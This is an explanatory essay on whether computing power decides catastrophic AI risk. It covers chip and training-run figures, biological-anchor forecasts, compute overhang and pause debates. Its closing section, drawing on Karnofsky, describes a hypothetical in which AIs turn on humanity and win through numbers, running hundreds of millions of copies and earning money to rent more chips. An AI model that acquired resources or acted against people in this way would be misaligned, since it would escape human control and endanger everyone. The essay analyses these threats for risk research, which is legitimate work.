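# Computing Power as the Decisive Variable in Catastrophic AI Risk

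## What computing power is and what is claimed about it

Compute is the computing power that people use to build and run AI systems. They measure it by the number of arithmetic operations a job takes or the number of chips available. It is the largest expense in AI development, and governments have begun to write laws and export controls around it. Some people who expect humans to lose control of AI believe that the amount of compute in the world, more than any particular algorithm (a model's design and training procedure), determines whether AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. They also believe that AI would harm people through this hardware. This view combines several claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

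### Chips, operations and what they are for

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training and using it consist mainly of multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of these calculations at the same time. The main ones are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that supplies most of the public figures on this subject. Its overview *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Each draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the 2022 chip does seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

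The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. Nvidia's H100, the flagship chip of 2022, peaks at about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s. Analysts use it to compare computing power, and Epoch AI defines one "H100-equivalent" as the peak performance of one H100. The amount of work in a FLOP varies slightly, because a chip can use more or less precise numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, and over the years developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or even 4-bit ones.

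Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time someone runs it, and using more of it also increases capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains on hard reasoning tasks from letting models generate intermediate steps before they answer. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas before committing to a final training run.

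That last use is large, though easy to overlook. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compare those disclosures with their own estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The figure for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%. Most of the remainder went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

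### One training run, worked through

Suppose a developer trains for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips average, and it falls below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another.

- Peak speed of the cluster: 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP/s
- Speed actually achieved: 10^20 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s
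- Duration: 90 days × 86,400 seconds = about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds
- Training compute: 4 × 10^19 × 7.8 × 10^6 = about 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The inputs are realistic for a leading developer in mid-2024, when the biggest sites had about 100,000 H100s. The 40% is somewhat high. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which would lower the total to between 1.2 and 2.7 × 10^26. They assume even less for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The run could also last longer than 90 days. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and puts the practical limit near nine months, which would triple the result.

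Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. The estimates below show how existing models compare. All of them come from Epoch AI, though the one for Grok 4 is from a separate summary, which describes Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

| Model (developer) | Estimated training compute, FLOP | Confidence label | Relative to the worked run |
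|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 7% |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | 12% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 48% |
| Grok-3 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | 148% |
| Grok 4 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | about 5 × 10^26 | None given | about 160% |

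The quality of these numbers varies widely. Meta published Llama's size and the amount of data it trained on, and the FLOP count follows from those by multiplication. Where a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Claude Opus 4 entry is closer to a reasoned guess, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 in its notes. The detailed list stops in mid-2025. If the growth trend since 2020 has continued, the largest runs of 2026 should be well above anything in the table.

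Raw FLOP counts leave out how well a developer uses them. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that efficiency. If a new training method gets the same results from half the FLOP, the worked run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, with no new chips. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the policy institute IAPS arguing that compute is the most important input to AI, reports that in late 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 matched the GPT-4 of 2023 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. Better chips account for part of that saving, so the gain from algorithms alone was smaller than tenfold.

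### How much there is, and how fast it grows

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, for a total increase of around 10,000 times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites an Epoch analysis that attributes about 40% of this growth to more chips, 33% to longer training runs and 27% to better chips. If runs stop getting longer at around nine months, growth will lose the third that came from longer runs, unless developers make up the difference with more or better chips.

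The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The top laboratories have outpaced the supply by buying or renting a growing share of the world's AI compute, which they can keep doing only until they have most of it. Epoch AI points out that others still hold a lot of it.

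As of November 2026, the largest known AI data centre by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, it could finish the worked 90-day run in six days if SpaceXAI devoted the whole site to it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* places Colossus 2 second by electrical power, with 946 megawatts, behind a site that Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle, with about 1,037. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, which fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. Epoch AI bases them on satellite images, permits, visible cooling equipment and company disclosures.

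According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a slower doubling time of nine months for leading machines over a longer period, although the two series cover slightly different things. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028 on current construction plans.

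Each developer's compute is spread across more than one site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI a median of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The ranges are too wide to be sure whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more. Of these laboratories, only OpenAI has published its capacity over time, which it measured in electrical power. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In 2025 it divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving its users.

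Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year, including leases, power contracts and upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI has since described AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

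Nearly all of these estimates come from one institute, so they are not independent checks on one another. The overall trend is still hard to doubt, because company accounts show the spending and satellite images show the buildings. Figures for individual models and sites are much less reliable.

### Runaway AI and the four claims

Runaway AI means AI whose capability or spread grows faster than people can direct or stop. One way this could happen is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better systems, which then do the research faster, so that years of progress fit into months or less. Bengio and colleagues consider such a dramatic acceleration plausible before 2030, but they also consider it plausible that progress will continue at its present pace or plateau. Some researchers think better software could drive the whole process on a roughly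 fixed stock of chips, which they call a software-driven intelligence explosion.

People who say that compute is what matters in all this may mean any of four things.

- The capability claim: enough compute yields dangerous AI almost whatever the algorithm. The "almost" is necessary, since no amount of arithmetic spent on weather forecasts will produce a system that can plan. The claim has to be about learning methods of a broadly familiar kind, and it is that the choice among them matters little next to the scale.
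- The speed claim: the stock of compute sets how fast a runaway can go, because AI researchers need chips to run on and chips for their experiments.
- The means claim: compute is what a hostile or indifferent AI would use to harm people, for instance by running millions of copies of itself.
- The lever claim: compute is the best input to restrict, because chips are physical goods that governments can find, count and withhold, while ideas and data are not.

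The full view, that compute decides the outcome and would also be the instrument of harm, depends on at least the capability claim and the means claim. A government that wants a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law applies to a model, needs to defend only the lever claim. Arguments about compute often mistake evidence for the lever claim for evidence for the capability claim, or the reverse.

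The lever claim can hold even where the capability claim fails. IAPS compares compute to oil in the Second World War, when shortages hampered Germany and, after the American embargo of 1941, Japan. A country with plenty of fuel but poor engineers will have a poor air force, yet withholding fuel is still an effective way to weaken an air force. Compute could likewise be necessary for dangerous AI but never sufficient, and easier to control than the other ingredients.

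There is some evidence that compute is not sufficient, at least at the scales tried so far. Grok 4 is the largest known training run in the table, yet *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. One disappointing model cannot settle much, however, because the capability claim is about what happens at some sufficiently large scale, and its proponents can reply that nobody has reached that scale yet.

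The capability claim could also be true and the lever claim false. If enough compute yields danger whatever the algorithm, the lever claim depends on how much is enough. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that compute is particularly promising to govern, but they concede that AlphaFold 2 is a hard case. This protein-folding model outperformed humans after training with fewer than 10^23 operations. The cluster in the worked example could perform 10^23 operations in about 42 minutes. If a dangerous specialised model needed no more, a limit low enough to catch it would also catch many harmless models of the same size, and far too many people would own the necessary chips.

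GPT-5 may be a case where compute determined how fast AI progressed but not how capable the model was. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so the better model did not come from the larger training run. But total development compute was probably higher, because OpenAI's research compute budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion or so in 2025, and much of that kind of budget is spent on experiments. On that reading, a better algorithm made GPT-5 more capable, as an opponent of the capability claim would expect, but the supply of chips for experiments may still have determined how soon OpenAI found it. A software-driven intelligence explosion would be the opposite case. A gigantic training run might produce the first AI able to do research, and progress might then accelerate with hardly any new chips.

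The means claim depends least on the other three, since where a system comes from and how it does harm are different questions. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at the same time, or billions of agents based on more efficient open models. A dangerous system built with a clever algorithm and a modest cluster could still do its damage by running on that hardware. Conversely, a system from the largest training run in history might need only a handful of servers to do harm, for example by deceiving a few officials or helping somebody build a weapon.

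FLOP counts are also a poor guide to how much of this hardware exists, because running agents depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. According to a November 2026 data release listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6 times. A government could perfectly enforce a threshold on training compute without reducing any of that capacity, which includes the chips that, on the means claim, an AI would use against people.

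## Arguments from the brain and from idle hardware

The oldest argument for treating hardware as the decisive variable starts from the human brain, which produces intelligence with a finite amount of processing. If researchers can estimate that amount, they can predict when computers will match it, and on this view intelligent machines should arrive at about the same time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began working on the estimate in the early 1970s. He wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power".

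### Counting the brain's operations

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand it well and robots have to do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10^9, instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

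The last multiplication, from the retina to the whole brain, is the weak step. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his first estimate, in the 1970s, compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and gave 10^12. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13. Scaling by volume instead gave a figure a hundred times his first. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the whole exercise was irrelevant because he believed that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

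In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which would make the two figures consistent. This check now looks weak, because Deep Blue needed its speed only as a result of its design, and a better design needs much less. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, believes a network with fewer than 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) can play superhuman chess, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses, the connections between neurons.

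Later estimates count signals between neurons, as Joe Carlsmith did in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. According to Byrnes, Carlsmith estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each. Byrnes argues for the low end of both ranges. The blogger Scott Alexander uses 10^15 FLOP/s in *Biological Anchors* but adds that an AI might need more or less, since engineers may use operations more or less efficiently than evolution did.

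| Estimate | Speed for one human-level mind, FLOP/s | H100 chips at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10^12 | 0.001 |
| Moravec, 1990s | 10^14 | 0.1 |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10^14 ("more than enough") | 0.1 |
| Figure discussed by Alexander | 10^15 | 1 |
| Carlsmith's range | 10^13 to 10^17 | 0.01 to 100 |
| Median forecast on the site Metaculus, early 2023 | 3 × 10^17 | 300 |

The table treats Moravec's instructions as FLOP, which is only roughly right. The estimates differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, but even the highest requires only 300 chips, and designers have shipped millions. Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach his target by about 2030. By Byrnes's estimate, a high-end gaming computer was already fast enough in 2023. Developers have had enough speed to match the brain's operations for years, so they must have lacked something besides speed.

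### From running a mind to training one

A model with random parameters cannot do useful work, just as a newborn's brain cannot do an adult's. People who emphasize hardware have therefore shifted their focus from the speed of a finished mind to the compute needed to train one. Moravec anticipated this, expecting manufacturers to train robots on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own processors.

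Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, explains why compute might beat ingenuity. AI researchers tend to work as if the amount of compute were fixed, so they improve their programs by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but then progress stalls. Meanwhile computing keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler, more general method overtakes the program by using far more compute. Sutton says this happened in chess, where massive search beat programs full of human chess knowledge, and about twenty years later in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods that relied on knowledge of words and phonemes in a 1970s competition. In computer vision, researchers have discarded hand-designed edge detectors for networks that learn. He concludes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation".

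Sutton's essay supports a weaker claim than the capability claim it is often cited for. He names two families of methods, search and learning, that seem to keep improving as compute grows, and he objects to other methods because they stop improving. Choosing a method that scales over one that doesn't is a choice of algorithm, and in his own examples that choice decided the outcome. He thinks the human knowledge that researchers add on top matters little. He also discusses only successes, leaving out general methods that had plenty of compute and failed. The twenty years between the chess and Go victories brought new learning methods as well as faster chips, so we can't tell from that history how much each contributed.

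Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the argument in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and in what year a developer could afford it. According to Epoch AI's summary, she treats the brain as proof that some amount of "training" produces general intelligence. Since nobody knows what to count as the brain's training, she uses six answers, or anchors.

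The lifetime anchor counts the processing one brain does from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts the processing of every nervous system since the first neurons, on the assumption that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time with, on average, the processing power of a nematode worm. The other four anchors start with a model that does as much processing as a brain for each second's worth of human experience. The training total is that amount multiplied by the number of seconds of experience the model needs.

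The number of seconds depends on how many parameters the model has. The genome anchor sets the parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, and the three neural network anchors set it to what a present-day network of that processing power would have. The number of seconds also depends on the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. This might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra considers the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the report, and her range for it runs from one second to a billion seconds.

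| Anchor | Median training compute, FLOP | Cotra's weight | Multiple of Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 20 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 200,000 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2 million |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60 million |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 20 billion |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 200 trillion |

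The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. To estimate what training runs would be affordable, Cotra assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of compute halves about every two and a half years, and that nobody will spend more than 1% of the largest economy's GDP on a training run. She estimated a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

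The last column uses the estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the largest run with a published figure. Cotra's totals assume 2020 algorithms, so they should be adjusted for better methods. At the rate of improvement she assumed, Grok 4 falls short of the lifetime anchor by a factor of roughly four to six instead of 20. If physical compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would pass 10^28 FLOP in 2027 and 10^32 in about 2033, though the supply of chips makes it doubtful that such fast growth can last that long.

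Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times the computation a brain performs in 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time, which is about 10^9 seconds. She raised the figure partly because engineers' designs are usually worse than nature's, and partly because a low figure would have implied a substantial chance that training runs the size of the one for AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, would be enough. Google passed the unadjusted 10^24 in 2022 with PaLM, a language model that took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 used 500 times the unadjusted figure and has not caused change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

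This rules out the simplest version of the capability claim, that a lifetime's worth of operations is enough with any reasonable learning method. Either the brain does much more than 10^15 FLOP/s, or it learns more from each operation than current models do. If it learns more, the algorithm matters a great deal. The higher anchors are still untested, because no developer has come within a factor of 100,000 of them. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* proposes lowering the evolution total from 10^41 to 1.79 × 10^40, but such a small correction does not help when the anchors span thirteen powers of ten.

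### A machine that is not a brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI will probably cause human extinction, rejects the method altogether. He argues that a machine with a different design uses its operations differently, so we cannot infer from the brain's total how many the machine will need, or when somebody will work out how to build it. Alexander quotes his example of Go in *Bio Anchors*. If algorithms only doubled in efficiency every two or three years, a team in 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the game ten years later. Yudkowsky thinks this is absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to publish ways of training networks with many layers, and extra chips would not have made up for the missing methods.

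This is a good objection to the claim that ideas and chips substitute for each other at a steady rate. It is a weaker objection to the broader case for compute, since researchers may need cheap chips to find the ideas or to notice that they work. Epoch AI points out that many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them.

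Yudkowsky has said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on an Intel 286, a chip from 1982, and that human researchers, given a hundred or a thousand years, might manage it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes doubts the claim about the 286, which can address only 16 megabytes of memory and is probably too slow to process live video. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", he makes a much milder claim that he thinks is enough to change the argument.

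Byrnes believes that large language models will never reach superintelligence, and that researchers will eventually find a different learning algorithm that will. His evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it let people invent farming, science and rockets without a new design for each. He guesses that a machine using the same principles would need about one gaming chip to train and run, and a thousand times less training compute than developers were using for language models in 2022.

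Measured against PaLM, that comes to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which a chip running at 10^14 FLOP/s could complete in under ten months. But a brain running at the same rate does about 10^23 FLOP in 30 years, forty times as much. The training figure therefore makes sense only if the machine can learn with far fewer operations than the brain uses, which Byrnes thinks it can. In the 2023 essay he allows a saving of perhaps a factor of 100 for writing the brain's algorithm directly for a chip instead of imitating its neurons, and he admits that he does not justify that number.

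Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people or groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known, and that getting there from the first impressive results would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. If he is right, the lever claim is seriously weakened. Governments would gain little by monitoring every large data centre, because the researchers who worry him are working on small experimental models and publishing the results.

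The cortex is good evidence that an algorithm of this kind exists, but poor evidence that anyone is about to find it. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of the cortex but no working simulation, and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in lucrative technologies. He tentatively guesses that finding the algorithm will take 5 to 25 years.

Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) uses the brain to argue almost the reverse. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, the least energy that physics allows for the work. Cannell replies that this is the wrong comparison, because a synapse performs something like an analogue multiplication, which needs orders of magnitude more energy than flipping one switch, and the brain also uses energy for its wiring. He thinks the brain is close to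 as efficient as a computer can be under those practical constraints. Chip makers are running into the limits of miniaturisation and still have not matched the brain's efficiency.

Cannell thinks the brain's software is good too. On his account, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, about three times larger and learning for about three times longer. Together with some smaller changes, this gave it roughly ten times the training compute, which was enough for language. He concludes that any sufficiently flexible learning method will work, and that intelligence grows in proportion to training compute. This argument gives a reason for the capability claim, and it led him to predict that human-level AI would need about as much training compute as GPT-4, and superintelligence far more. It also leaves little room for an AI to make itself thousands of times more efficient by rewriting itself.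 In a follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he specifically denies that an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours.

Several readers told Cannell that efficiency was the wrong thing to measure. Birds may fly further than jets on the same energy, but jets are faster and carry passengers. Similarly, an AI can fill a building and use the output of a power station, which no brain can. One reader reported that Cannell agreed energy would not be a tight constraint on early human-level AI. Cannell's argument therefore implies a limit on how much a given stock of chips can gain from better software, but not on how capable an AI could become with more chips. If anything, it makes the number of chips more important.

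Cannell and Byrnes reach different conclusions, but both see the brain as running one general learning algorithm, and Cannell's total of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP for 30 years of learning overlaps with what Byrnes's figures imply before his discount. They disagree about whether today's networks already have that algorithm. Cannell wrote in 2023 that networks trained with a lifetime's compute captured much, but not all, of human intelligence. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that no AI could start a company by itself and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, as groups of people can.

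They also differ over memory. Cannell estimates that 30 years of learning moves 10^23 to 10^25 bytes in and out of memory, or at least 10^14 bytes a second. AI chips move data 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than they calculate, so by his count a chip with 10^14 FLOP/s would move data at least 100 times too slowly, and the box in the basement would have to be a room full of chips. Byrnes answers that the brain has learned much less than its 100 trillion synapses suggest. He puts it at no more than 100 billion bits, or about 12 gigabytes, which would fit on a gaming chip. If an algorithm needed as little computation as Byrnes expects but as much memory traffic as Cannell expects, many universities and companies could still run it.

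### Compute overhang

If a new method needed so little hardware, it would arrive in a world with an enormous surplus. This surplus is called compute overhang, or hardware overhang in older texts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, defines it in much the same way on its reference page *Hardware overhang*.

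In this original sense, an overhang builds up while software lags behind hardware. Companies buy chips for other purposes, and the stock grows every year. When somebody writes the first program capable of powerful AI, its owner can run many copies by diverting existing chips, since copying a program costs almost nothing. The world then goes from no powerful AI systems to a great many almost at once. AI Impacts contrasts this with the case where the software comes first, while the hardware is still expensive. The first powerful AIs would then be few and costly, and their number could grow only as fast as factories made chips.

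More recent writers often use "overhang" in a different sense, to mean that developers could quickly make the largest training runs much larger with hardware they already have or could easily buy, and without a new kind of software. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site could perform 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, about nine times the total used to train Grok 4. That is an overhang in the later sense, although the true gap is probably smaller because the biggest runs of 2026 have probably outgrown Grok 4. A developer that used all its chips for one training run would have no overhang in the later sense, but there would be a large one in the original sense when training ended if the finished model needed few chips to run.

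The two arguments combine when someone finds a more efficient training method. Suppose the best existing model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, as Grok 4 did, and a team with access to Colossus 2 discovers how to get the same ability from a thousandth of the compute.

- Speed of the site: 1.5 million × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s
- Time to match the best model with the old method: 5 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^20) = about 830,000 seconds, or ten days
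- Time with the new method: about 830 seconds, or 14 minutes
- Effective compute of a 90-day run with the new method: 4.7 × 10^27 × 1,000 = 4.7 × 10^30 FLOP

The 90-day run would have about 9,000 times the effective compute of the best existing model. At fivefold growth a year, developers using the old method would need between five and six years to reach that level. After the run, the same site could run millions of copies of the resulting model if each needed 10^14 FLOP/s.

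The team's progress depends on its chips as well as its idea. The table gives the effective compute of a 90-day run as a multiple of the best existing model's.

| Chips available (H100-equivalents) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.009 | 9 |
| 150,000 | 0.9 | 900 |
| 1.5 million | 9 | 9,000 |

Hardware and algorithms multiply each other's effects, so neither matters more in the arithmetic. But chips accumulate gradually, over years of construction that outsiders can watch, while someone can think of a new algorithm in an afternoon. The new algorithm would trigger a sudden jump in capability, and the available hardware would determine its size. Even a brilliant algorithm would produce only a modest jump if there were few chips, and a huge stock of chips would produce steady growth without a new algorithm.

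The example favors the new method in two ways. It assumes that a thousandfold saving found in small experiments holds at the largest scale, though the saving might well shrink. It also leaves out the failed runs and debugging that come before a successful run, which currently take up most of a developer's research compute. A thirtyfold saving would still produce a run with 280 times the effective compute of the best existing model.

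### Whether a pause makes things worse

Some people concerned about AI risk have concluded from this that developers should go faster. Suppose governments ban progress in AI capabilities for five years while chip makers keep improving their products. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train far larger models, and capabilities jump to or near the level they would have reached without the ban. Society would have had no chance to get used to the stages in between, and safety researchers would have had less time with the most advanced models. If developers instead keep using as much of the available compute as they can, no large surplus builds up and each advance is small.

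The size of the leap depends on who keeps buying chips. If computation per dollar kept rising as it did between 2016 and 2022, the same budget would buy about ten times as much computation after five years. If quarterly sales of computing power also kept growing at their recent rate, they would be nearly 100 times greater by the end of the ban. But AI developers are the main customers for these chips, and a ban would remove much of their reason to buy.

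AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) tests the argument against history. It searches several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external halted a technology, its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up rapidly. The closest match was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could get those engines, the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite return to its old trend and soon stalled again. Optical cables did pause and then fully catch up, but technical difficulties in the cables themselves caused the delay. In a later discussion of the paper, its author considered the American navy between the world wars as another possible case and still concluded that overhang is uncommon.

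He suggests several reasons: governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and talented people leave a field that has been shut down, and demand for the input falls. He draws a comparison with nuclear power, where even enthusiasts for deregulation hope only to return to the construction costs of the 1960s, not to reach where the old trend would have led by now.

A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that most technologies are held back by research into them, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which gets cheaper during a pause. This limits what we can learn from the historical cases. It is also awkward for people who hold the capability claim, because the more strongly they believe that compute determines capability, the more seriously they have to take the danger of letting compute accumulate.

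Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the case for racing in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call racing suicidal because nobody knows how to make AIs care about what their designers want, and building more capable AIs sooner does not solve that problem. They also doubt that using up the spare chips would keep progress gradual. Intelligence may have thresholds, as the step from chimpanzees to humans suggests, and an AI that needed much of the world's compute could still discover algorithms and chip designs that let thousands of faster AIs run soon afterwards. They see a lot of room to make AI more efficient, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

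Cannell would dispute both points, since he thinks the brain is near the practical limit and that language was a one-time transition. Their third point, which depends on neither, is that if training needs more compute than running the finished model, the end of training frees a large stock of chips, and racing has created the overhang it was supposed to prevent.

They add that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. They present this as evidence of bad faith, which would not make the argument wrong. The spending matters more, because OpenAI's capacity grew more than ninefold in the next two years and demand from developers like it pays for new chip factories. Racing therefore increases the supply of hardware, whereas the case for racing assumes that the supply grows at its own pace while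 developers try to keep up.

A pause that covered chip production as well as training would avoid most of the build-up, but it would be harder to negotiate and would not remove existing chips. Byrnes thinks those chips are more than enough for the kind of AI he describes. On his view, the overhang has existed for years, and both a ban on large training runs and a race to use every data centre would leave it available to whoever finds the algorithm.

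## How computing power could become the means of harm

Chips do not harm people by themselves, so anyone who claims that computing power could become the means of harm has to explain how. One explanation is that the chips would run so many AI workers that people could not resist them. Another is that an AI would keep building hardware until people ran out of land and energy, or until the waste heat made the Earth too hot to live on. No AI has come close to doing either, so both explanations rely on argument and arithmetic.

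### Defeat by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity by their numbers. He asks whether AIs would win if they turned on people, and leaves aside why they might. Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that could hack software worldwide, manipulate people and develop weapons that no army could match. Karnofsky agrees that this would be enough, but he thinks much less capable AIs could also win. He imagines AIs that can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and estimates how many there could be.

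He adapts his figures from Cotra's report on biological anchors, assuming that such AI arrives fairly early, around 2036:

- Compute to train the system: 10^30 FLOP
- Compute to run one copy: 10^14 FLOP/s
- Running time from the same amount of compute: 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The developer could use as much compute as it had just spent on training to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and could look for ways to fit more copies on each chip.

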